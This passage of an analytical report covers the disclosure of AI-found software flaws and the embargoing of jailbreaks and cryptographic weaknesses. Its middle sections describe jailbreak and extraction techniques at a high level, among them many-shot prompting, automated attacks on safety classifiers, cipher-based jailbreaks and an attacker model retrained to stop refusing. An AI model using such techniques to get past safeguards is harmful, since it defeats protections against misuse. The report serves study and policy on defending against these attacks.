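| Judged valid by those firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reports that maintainers answered | 1,451 | 3,635 |
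| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because the May figures cover only Mythos Preview and the November figures also include other Claude models. Anthropic also lowered some totals in November after finding that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another.

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%. That is still low, and the number of recent reports explains only part of it. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the reports made by 22 May were probably mistaken or duplicates, since Anthropic had sent 1,129 of them without outside review, at the maintainers' request.

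Many confirmed flaws have no deadline, because the disclosure period starts only when Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers. By November, outside firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 of them had then gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,000 or so were duplicates or flaws that nobody intends to fix. Anthropic attributes the backlog of confirmed but unreported flaws to limited capacity. These flaws stay secret until Anthropic gets to them, however long that takes.

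The early deadlines passed without the full publication that the policy seemed to promise. In June, nearly three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity found that it still revealed only the original 27 findings, all fixed. Ten others had passed 90 days without publication, and another 168 would do so within a month. By 20 August every flaw in the May total had reached its 90-day deadline, and by 4 October the 135-day limit had passed too.

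On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 entries from the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws, and a shorter list of GitHub advisories, many for the same flaws. Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE entries by then. Two weeks later Anthropic acknowledged that it was still withholding reports on serious flaws that had passed their 90-day deadline, without saying how many. It gave the maintainers 30 more days, until mid-December, and said it would then publish the reports. Zorz pointed out that these flaws had already passed a deadline three times as long.

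The published details support much of the April announcement. Of the 95 public CVE entries, 52 are rated high or critical. The entries include a memory flaw in Firecracker, a program that runs virtual machines, and it fits the description of the unnamed flaw from April. They also include the FreeBSD flaw, which Garrity had found missing from the ledger in June.

Reviewers agreed less often with Claude's severity ratings when it rated a flaw critical. The 89% agreement that Anthropic reported in April was based on only 198 reports, and Carlini and colleagues suggested that it could mean there were over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. By November the sample had grown to 1,868, and exact agreement was 88%. But of the 302 flaws that Claude rated critical, the reviewers agreed on only 170, or 56%, and rated most of the others high.

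The reviewers rated 1,222 of the 1,868 flaws high-severity and 189 critical. If the same proportions held for all 6,009 valid findings, about 3,900 would be high-severity and 600 critical. The claim of thousands of serious flaws looks sound, but the suggestion of over a thousand critical ones doesn't yet have enough support. Anthropic hired the reviewers, though, and the public can check only the flaws it has published. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so it can't settle the April claims about closed-source browsers and operating systems.

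### Maintainers with too many reports

Shorter deadlines put more pressure on maintainers, some of whom were already struggling in April. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, started the mailing-list discussion that Bachmeyer later joined. In his opening message, he wrote that he was tempted to assume that any flaw found with a language model was "trivially discoverable by others", and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. He also asked whether short embargoes would reduce the risk from AI services that train on their users' prompts, since a model might reveal one user's prompts to another user.

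Dahlman replied that a flaw found with a small open-weight model on a home computer is much easier to rediscover than one that took Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He also argued that language models' ability to find flaws had improved faster than their ability to write secure code. Abandoning embargoes wouldn't create more people to write fixes, and every public alarm would interrupt those already writing them.

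The next day Stanley explained why he had raised the idea. His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but they were handling so many reports in private that details were leaking by accident before fixes were ready or software distributors had enough warning. Some developers also relied so heavily on AI services that they resisted being told not to use them on embargoed flaws. Like Bachmeyer, Stanley thought more people could help with fixes if reports were public.

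The worry about training data is probably the weaker part of the case. Stanley's colleagues told him that new data took about six months to reach a public model, twice as long as his projects' longest embargo. Dahlman noted that the mailing lists they used allowed only 14 days. Independent searching is a more serious problem. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A criminal group could afford the whole search, although "trivially discoverable" still overstates how easy the flaw was to find.

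Stanley didn't adopt his own proposal. He decided to keep reminding colleagues to avoid unnecessary embargoes and to be careful about using shared AI services on secret flaws. That seems sensible, because the accidents he described come from having too many embargoes at once. Saving embargoes for the most dangerous flaws would make each one easier to keep.

Large companies have offered some help. In June the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Anthropic also tries to include a proposed patch with each report and to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of reports.

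Projects differ in how many reports they can manage. While Anthropic was checking and submitting the first flaw from an earlier search of Firefox, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked Anthropic to submit everything in bulk without validating each one first. A small volunteer project could hardly cope with that.

### How Google and OpenAI differ

Google's Project Zero has removed more discretion from its disclosure policy than Anthropic has. On 13 November 2026 it replaced its 90+30 policy with "Full 90", under which it publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not there is a patch. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team has also abolished the 14-day grace period and the 30-day wait after a patch (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

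For now, the change delays publication for vendors that act quickly. Under the old policy, a patch on day 47 led to publication on day 77, whereas now the details stay private until day 90. But if a vendor patches on day 83, its users now get seven days to install the patch instead of 30. Once the deadline is 30 days, even a patch on day 20 will leave users only ten days.

Silvanovich argues against a separate wait on the grounds that attackers with language models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping the details private after that gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic has evidence for this view. Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and produced eight complete attacks from 21 Windows patches. Public models could also build some exploits when Anthropic turned off their safeguards.

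Anthropic nevertheless keeps a 30-day wait. It can still help against attackers who don't have a capable model, and even Mythos Preview failed on more than half of the Firefox patches. Silvanovich herself calls instant exploitation an imperfect assumption. But waiting helps less as capable models spread, and it remains just as much of a hindrance to defenders who need the details to look for break-ins.

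The companies also disagree about severity. Anthropic gives maintainers less time to fix the most serious flaws because those can do the most damage. Silvanovich argues, in effect, that severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw, so Project Zero uses one deadline for everything it reports. This is easier for Project Zero because it reports only flaws with a substantial security impact. A single deadline also saves work, since the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and negotiating over each fix was becoming unmanageable.

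Project Zero is shortening the deadline in stages because vendors objected to an immediate cut. Some warned that they would have to fix the flaws it reports before more dangerous ones reported by others. Others might decide that they could never meet the deadline and stop trying. The team still makes exceptions when attackers are using a flaw, when others have already published the details or when the vendor asks for publication. It also expects to make rare exceptions for hardware, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown.

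OpenAI sets no deadline for publishing the details of a flaw. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) says that the company usually publishes only with the consent of the vendor or maintainer. It may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, if the vendor can't be reached or isn't acting with enough diligence, or if publication is essential to protect the public interest, among other reasons. The lack of a deadline suits a volunteer project that is trying hard to fix a difficult flaw, but it puts less pressure on a slow vendor, which may reasonably doubt that OpenAI will ever publish.

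This approach worked in a recent case involving PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw. Over about two months, OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies worked on two flaws and prepared protections for websites before announcing the flaws. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that another security company, Wiz, had independently found both. This didn't break the embargo because Wiz reported the flaws and joined the effort.

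*AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI turned the experience into a five-stage plan for future flaws, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. From January, Anthropic will normally allow 30 days for such a flaw, about half the time the PHP work took.

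## Can a jailbreak be kept back until it is fixed?

The developer of an AI model usually can't fix a jailbreak by changing faulty code, as PHP's maintainers could with their two flaws. A model refuses dangerous requests because training has made refusal likely, and a jailbreak works where that training fails. Many developers add *classifiers*, separate models that screen requests and answers for harmful content. But classifiers also learn from examples, and can miss harmful content that doesn't resemble those examples.

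According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a US government testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks for its users, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and found more than a dozen weaknesses. To address them, OpenAI had to change the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

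### What a fix can do

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to reproduce more than ten thousand passages of its training data for about $200. Their accompanying post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, distinguishes the exploit from the vulnerability. OpenAI could easily filter out the kind of prompt used in the exploit, but it is much harder to fix the underlying vulnerability, which is that the model had memorised some of its training data and could depart from its trained behaviour.

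OpenAI filtered the prompts at about the time the paper came out. Within six weeks, engineers at Dropbox had found variants that passed the filter. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) reports that these also worked on GPT-4, which the first paper hadn't covered. OpenAI heard about the variants on 24 January 2024 and was blocking them by 29 January. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later described two attacks of this general kind, one more than the original paper.

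A developer can also try to block a whole class of attacks. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) describes two defenses against a jailbreak that relies on very long prompts. Retraining the model to refuse "merely delayed the jailbreak", because attackers could still succeed with more effort. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked much better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

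An attacker who keeps trying may still get through when a jailbreak works only 2% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail every time, and a developer can close an account that keeps setting off alarms. But a good software patch removes the flaw, while a jailbreak fix usually just makes success rarer, so someone has to decide how low the success rate must be before the embargo ends.

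Developers and researchers disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who quote this, reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The drop from 61% to 2% gives their view some support.

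AISI's own research partly supports Google. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attack that beat the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 against biological misuse. They call it "not a one-off vulnerability that can be patched", because it exploits basic properties of classifiers. The attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic's system and 800,000 against OpenAI's. These cost only $330 and $210 respectively, but they set off a great many alarms, and the researchers used accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. They therefore mainly recommend looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

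Both sides could be right, because they seem to mean different things by "fix". Blocking one known technique can take days, as OpenAI showed with Dropbox's variants. Making a model hard to jailbreak by any technique is an unsolved research problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves mention research that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

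An embargo on one technique needs only the first kind of fix, provided the fix also covers the variants a reader of the paper would try next, which OpenAI's first filter did not. Before publication, it would be sensible to have people who know the withheld details spend a few weeks trying to beat the fix.

### When one technique works on many models

A software flaw is usually in one product, though that product may be built into many others. Jailbreaks often work on models from competing companies that share no code. *Policy Pulse* calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". If an embargo ends when the first developer has a fix, the other developers' models are left exposed, but waiting until every developer has one may delay publication indefinitely.

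Researchers faced this choice with *Whisper Leak*, a flaw that leaks information through network traffic. It isn't a jailbreak, and providers could fix it by changing how their services send data. *Whisper Leak* (2025) reports that the researchers told 28 providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had dealt with the problem by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined to fix it, and several never answered despite repeated messages. The researchers published in November, after giving the "willing vendors" enough time to act. That seems the right rule, since waiting longer would have left customers of the companies that never answered exposed without knowing it.

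It can be hard to warn every affected developer about a jailbreak before its details are published. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found no disclosure channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors, so a researcher may have nowhere to send a report. Confidentiality agreements can also leave it unclear whether a researcher who has told one developer may warn another.

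There is no date by which every copy of an open-weight model will be safe. A company that runs such a model for its customers can put its own filter in front of it, and Breitenbach and Wood advise companies to do so because the ChatGPT attack also worked on popular open models. But an attacker who runs a private copy won't install the filter. If a technique works on both closed and open-weight models, an embargo can protect the closed ones until their developers respond, but for the open ones it can only delay the spread of the technique.

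### How long researchers waited and what they kept back

Nasr and colleagues followed the disclosure timetable used for software flaws. They noticed ChatGPT's odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 and realised on 31 July that it was outputting training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, with enough detail for anyone to repeat the attack. They also sent drafts to the makers of the open models they had studied.

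Anthropic published its work on many-shot jailbreaking in April 2024, before it had a complete fix. It had first briefed other developers in confidence, a practice it had called for in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*. The company thought a better fix would come sooner if more researchers worked on it, and that the attack was simple enough for others to discover anyway. It also judged that the models of the day couldn't yet cause catastrophic harm, so it was better to reveal the problem early. That last argument is much weaker now that models can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves.

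Davies and colleagues were more guarded in February 2026. They told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack at least six weeks before publishing, and both companies reproduced it and began working on defences. The paper explains the central idea but leaves out the code, the working attack text and many details of the algorithm. To check that they had left out enough, they watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the paper alone, and concluded that rebuilding it would take substantial further research.

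Few researchers test their own redactions this way, though it is an obvious step. The paper's impact statement omits the number of engineers and how long they tried. The result will also become less reliable over time, because AI agents are doing more of the engineering that was the obstacle.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) took nearly the opposite approach. Its researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026, and the disclosure process was still "ongoing" when they submitted the paper. It appeared in June with a database of attack features and prompt templates. The researchers had waited about three times as long as AISI's minimum, but they published far more detail. They argue that defenders need this material to understand what gets past current filters.

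Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, had trouble reporting the attack. Messages to Anthropic's reporting address in April and May got no meaningful reply, so Rivasseau wrote to individual researchers at the company until one answered. OpenAI engaged within days of a report on 20 May. Google didn't reply to two reports sent that same day. The paper came out in September and included the method but not the code.

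*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) had less to withhold, because it compares attacks that were already public. Its researchers told the developers which attacks worked best on which models and kept the harmful answers private.

| Finding | Who was told | Wait before publication | What was published | What stayed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of ChatGPT's training data (Nasr and colleagues, 2023) | OpenAI and makers of open models | 90 days | Full method and examples | Nothing needed to repeat it |
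| Many-shot jailbreaking (Anthropic, 2024) | Other AI developers | Not given | Full method and results | No technical details |
| Variants of the ChatGPT attack (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) | OpenAI | 55 days | Examples and a script for finding more | Nothing needed to repeat it |
| Automated attack on classifiers (Davies and colleagues, 2026) | Anthropic and OpenAI | At least 42 days | Central idea and success rates | Code, working attack text, many details |
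| Attack on several kinds of defence (*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies*, 2026) | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic | Over 130 days | Attack features and prompt templates | Not stated |
| Cipher-based jailbreak (Rivasseau, 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Over 100 days | Method and results | Code |
| Comparison of known attacks (*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, 2026) | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, LMSYS and Meta | Not given | Which attacks worked best on which models | Harmful answers |

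The length of the wait is a poor measure of how much protection it gave. OpenAI needed five days to block Dropbox's variants, so a wait of 55 days was ample. Six weeks wasn't enough to finish a defence against AISI's attack, and AISI relied on withholding details instead. When a fix is slow or partial, what is left out probably matters more than the publication date.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) tested an attack on three models and argues that a quick, reproducible report helps the field more than a thorough study six months later. It argues against waiting to run more experiments, but not against giving developers time to respond. A researcher could address most of the paper's concern about speed by telling developers at once and holding back the code while they work on a fix.

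### Publishing results without the prompts

Another approach is to publish how often attacks succeed and keep the prompts private. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 with an automated attacker, which succeeded in four of 15 conversations (26.7%). The paper omits the successful prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks, which researchers can request.

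Owiredu-Ashley didn't notify the developers, reasoning that the general strategies were already well known and the study had found no new technical flaw. Although that is a fair reason not to hold an embargo, it is a weak reason not to email the developers, who could still have used the exact prompts to improve their filters. Owiredu-Ashley considered those prompts dangerous enough to withhold from the paper.

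Readers can't do much with the success rates alone. Claude's 40% is two successes out of five and GPT-5.2's 20% is one out of five, as the paper warns. It also says the project releases the attacker, an open-weight model retrained to stop refusing to write attacks. Anyone with that model and enough computing power could generate new prompts, so withholding the old ones protects less than it appears to.

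MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, has a more developed rule. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests in 11 categories. Each system received every request directly and then in jailbreak form. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The public gets each system's overall grade and how much its safety dropped. Results for each category of harm and attack are averaged over all eight systems, so an attacker can't look up which model is weakest on weapons. MLCommons reserves the prompts, code and identity of the specific attacks, and the complete records, for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

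Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible and judge each item by the worst harm it could realistically cause. They consider:

- how severe and widespread the harm could be, and whether anyone could undo it
- whether the information has a lawful use
- whether attackers lack knowledge or physical materials
- how skilled the likely attackers are

This doesn't always lead to more secrecy. They expect never to publish anything more specific than the averages for weapons of mass harm. But they plan to publish results for each system in future for child sexual exploitation, which has no lawful use, because child-safety experts said organisations responding to such abuse would find those results valuable.

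Those results must wait until MLCommons can give reliable margins of error. Its automated judge still makes too many mistakes, and it would be unfair to name a system as unsafe on that evidence. The prompts have no release date, partly because developers could train their models to pass a published test without making them safer in general.

The restriction makes some results harder for outside readers to interpret. Three of the larger systems gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when not attacked. They may be robust, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have made errors. Only someone with access to the records can investigate. *JailbreakBench*, an earlier benchmark, instead requires people who submit attacks to publish them.

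### Waiting until the model is gone

Researchers could also wait until the developer retires the affected model. For a closed model, this is the clearest point at which to end the delay, because nobody can attack the model once the developer switches it off. Researchers then don't have to trust a filter or guess how many variants of the jailbreak it misses.

Rivasseau's paper comes close to this. Rivasseau doesn't expect to release the code, but considers it safe to publish once it is "useless" and defences are in place. One affected model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less than a year old and Anthropic had already scheduled it for retirement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and that the US government cut off access to it within days over a different alleged jailbreak. Fable 5 no longer had an option that Rivasseau's attack needed, so the attack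 mostly stopped working. Rivasseau had recommended removing the option and hoped the report had played a part, but had no evidence that it did.

Newer models aren't always safer. Rivasseau's attack failed on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because those models weren't capable enough to follow it, but it began to work on their more capable successors. Many-shot jailbreaking depended on the longer prompts that newer models accept, and it was often more effective on larger models. Anyone who withholds a technique until a model's successor is released therefore has to test it on the successor before publishing. If the technique still works, the new model's release is no reason to publish it.

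The condition also needs a deadline. "Useless" could mean that the attack fails on Anthropic's newest model, or on every model from all three companies, including those that never replied. Developers decide when to retire a model, and they may keep an old one running for years if customers depend on it. Open-weight models have no retirement date. For a closed model, a reasonable rule would be to publish when the affected model is retired or after a fixed period, whichever comes first, and to decide separately about the most dangerous details.

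### Selling early access

A company can also make money from an embargo. 0DIN collects jailbreak reports from researchers, passes them to the developers and sells other customers access before the public sees them. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones in August 2026, so about 89% were still behind the paywall. It offered customers "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that developers were using to fix their systems.

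The ten public reports shown on the page each give only a general description of a problem that affected more than one model. 0DIN rated all ten problems low in severity. Paying customers learn the details long before the public sees these descriptions.

There is a reasonable case for selling early access to jailbreak reports. A bank that has built a customer-service system on someone else's model can use the reports to protect itself before the developer finishes a fix. The fees can also help pay researchers, who might otherwise post their findings online or sell them to criminals.

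But the arrangement gives 0DIN a reason to prolong the secrecy, because early access is worth more the longer everyone else has to wait. Each new customer also adds another way for the details to leak. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk depends on who can buy access and what ends the delay. A fixed time limit, starting the day the developer receives the report, would remove much of the incentive to keep reports hidden.

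### Has publication led to misuse?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, but don't trace either group's methods to a research paper. These cases therefore can't show whether publishing a jailbreak after it is fixed is dangerous.

In the ChatGPT case, 62 days passed between the first paper on 28 November 2023 and the second fix on 29 January 2024, and during that time a reader could have found a variant that still worked. Dropbox's engineers did find one, and they reported it. They might have found it without the paper, because they had been studying related behaviour since April 2023. They don't mention any attacker who found one.

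*Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces a jailbreak that its creator had already made public, and argues that publication adds little danger because jailbreaks circulate freely in online communities. The argument is convincing for that jailbreak, but not for something like AISI's attack, which took months of research and which nobody is known to have posted.

Evidence that withholding prevents misuse is just as indirect. AISI's test with engineers suggests that its paper doesn't give readers a working attack, but the test measured difficulty rather than harm avoided. In early August 2023, before Nasr and colleagues had told OpenAI about ChatGPT's odd behaviour, several other people came across it, and at least one posted about it publicly. None of them realised that the model was reciting its training data. The behaviour was already public, so for the next three months the embargo protected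 an explanation of why it mattered.

Developers could learn more by searching their records of past and present requests for a known technique and comparing the number of attempts before and after its publication. Brian Martin did something similar in 2000 with defaced websites. Such counts would miss well-disguised attempts and would cover only closed models, because no one keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded ones.

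## What happens when the fix takes years, as with weakened encryption?

A developer can block a known jailbreak within days, and the work on PHP's two flaws took about two months. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption is much harder to repair, because the same few algorithms protect web traffic, software updates and passports around the world. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses of this kind with models they hadn't released. They told the US government, which publicly urged a faster move to new algorithms. Neither lab has published how its attacks work.

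### Why replacing encryption is slow

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, and lets anyone check a digital signature. It relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography depends on the discrete logarithm problem and gives similar security with much smaller keys.

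Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, and Recht (2026) notes in *Cryptopocalypse* that 32 years later people are still using RSA. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses algorithms that run on ordinary computers but rely on problems that a quantum computer is not expected to solve. The main US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

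The method for agreeing on keys is easier to replace. A browser and a website can use the new method as soon as both have the software, and many already do. Signatures take longer to replace. A device accepts a signature if it can trace the signature to a "root" key it already trusts, so an attacker needs only one weak root to forge signatures the device will accept. Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that signatures are therefore secure only after the last vulnerable root is gone. Upgrading 95% of the roots on a device provides much less than 95% of the protection.

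Official timetables suggest how long this takes. All US national security systems had to be ready by 2035 (Wiley Connect, *Migrating from Traditional Algorithms to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). In June 2026 a presidential order set earlier deadlines for the government's most important systems: the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys and the end of 2031 for signatures (Ars Technica, *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto*, 2026). A pilot project under the same order has until the end of 2027 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026).

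Some vulnerable assets will never get the fix. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are both dormant and vulnerable. Only someone with the private key can move a coin to a safer address, and many owners have lost theirs.

A slow fix makes it hard to say when an embargo should end. Once systems stop accepting the old digital signatures, a method for forging them is useless and fairly safe to publish. Secret messages are different, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting such recordings. New encryption doesn't protect old recordings, so publishing a way to break the old encryption in 2032 could still expose messages from 2026.

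Years of waiting also give others time to find the same weakness. If the rate of rediscovery were 1.3% a month, the low figure from the 2017 software studies, the chance that nobody else had found the weakness after four years would be exp(−0.013 × 48), or about 54%. At 5% a month, it would be about 9%. Nobody knows the true rate for encryption. These algorithms have survived decades of human study, which suggests a low rate, but that record is weak evidence of what new AI models will find.

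### Attacks that Anthropic could publish in full

Anthropic had an easier decision in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview developed, each at a computing cost of about $100,000.

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST, the US standards institute, was considering as a future standard. In 60 hours, the model found an attack that reduced the number of steps needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but users would need keys twice as long to get the security that HAWK's designers intended.

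The other attack was on a weakened form of AES, the standard method for encrypting data once two computers share a key. In full, this version of AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study shorter ones to gauge its safety margin. The model made the best known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster. An attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which is impossible in practice.

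Anthropic published both methods, with demonstration code for HAWK, because no system in use was at risk. It had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies to the US government and to companies. Nobody needed time to install a fix, so a delay of a month or two was enough. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, thought HAWK had stood a real chance of becoming a standard but now very likely would not. Publication kept a weak scheme out of use, which is a good argument for openness while an algorithm is still a proposal.

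Green also thought that checking results had become the bottleneck. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack is far too slow to run, so two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the method was right. Anthropic held back the full results of a third attack, on a shortened version of a cipher called LEA, because it hadn't finished investigating them, so that delay guarded against error rather than misuse.

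The company ended by asking how researchers should react if a model broke encryption that people were using. It called for academia, government and industry to work out an answer together.

### From private reports to a public warning

Some of the conversations may already have started by then. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the labs and the Trump administration had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and a government AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, and this stayed secret for months.

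It began to break down in late November, partly because of a separate discovery. That month Anthropic privately showed several cryptographers some new results on lattices, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. *How to Respond Not if but When* (Knodel, 2026) recounts what followed. On 26 November the journal *Nature* published a story speculating about a possible breakthrough. Then a website appeared for a new Cryptography Incident Review Group, listing well-known cryptographers and promising a statement. The group was meant to provide calm, expert advice, but people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

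Anthropic published the lattice results on 30 November, and the group published its assessment with them. The group found no practical break of any standard in use. The new attack would need more computation than attacks cryptographers already knew about. Shafi Goldwasser, who won computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, for work on the foundations of cryptography, adds that the attack needs an astronomically large quantum computer and doesn't improve on the known attacks that use ordinary computers (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

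The same day, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break encryption. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), which quotes the report, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

On 2 December the NSA advised the operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said in a joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies endorsed the advice that day. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, followed on 3 December with a short statement that named no vulnerable algorithm.

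Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December. Each company had been testing models it hadn't released, and each had discovered on its own that some of the cryptography used online is weaker than people thought. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers. They had brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

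They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They gave no reason for withholding the dates, but it may be that a date would help rivals work out which generation of model was good enough. They also gave no date or event after which they would release the details.

Keeping the two sets of findings separate matters because they have opposite implications. A reader who thought Anthropic had broken lattice-based cryptography might delay adopting ML-KEM, the replacement that the NSA wants people to install quickly.

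### What the warning gave away

Administrators can't replace weak algorithms unless someone tells them which ones to look for. The NSA therefore published a list of things to check, and experts began reading it for clues within hours.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used cryptography software, noticed that the list covered elliptic curves other than two of the larger ones, including the 256-bit curves that most of the internet uses, such as P-256. RSA wasn't on the list, and the NSA suggested RSA with longer keys, or a larger curve, as a stopgap for systems that couldn't yet use post-quantum signatures. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since the agencies mentioned no great advance in building quantum ones.

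The inference is plausible but not certain. In *What do we do with keys?*, security developer Garrett (2026) points out that the NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each broad family, so an algorithm missing from the approved list isn't necessarily insecure. Garrett did find the wording of the new advice slightly odd.

Other hints came from people who may have known more. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote on 2 December that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) notes that Prince then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines. On 3 December Bruce Schneier added to a blog post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken"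 more loosely than most people do. *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) observed that the rumours had gone from vague to specific by 5 December.

The price of Bitcoin, whose signatures use a 256-bit elliptic curve, also fell in response, reaching a two-year low by 3 December, according to Constantin (2026) in *Prince*. Google and Mozilla sped up their own moves to new encryption.

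Only some of what circulated that week has official backing.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Standing on 7 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption now in use | The labs and US agencies | Confirmed |
| The post-quantum standards are unaffected | The labs | Stated by the labs, and NIST remains confident in them |
| The weaknesses are in 256-bit elliptic curves | Valsorda's reading of the NSA's list, and Schneier's unnamed source | Inferred |
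| The attack runs on ordinary computers | Valsorda | Inferred |
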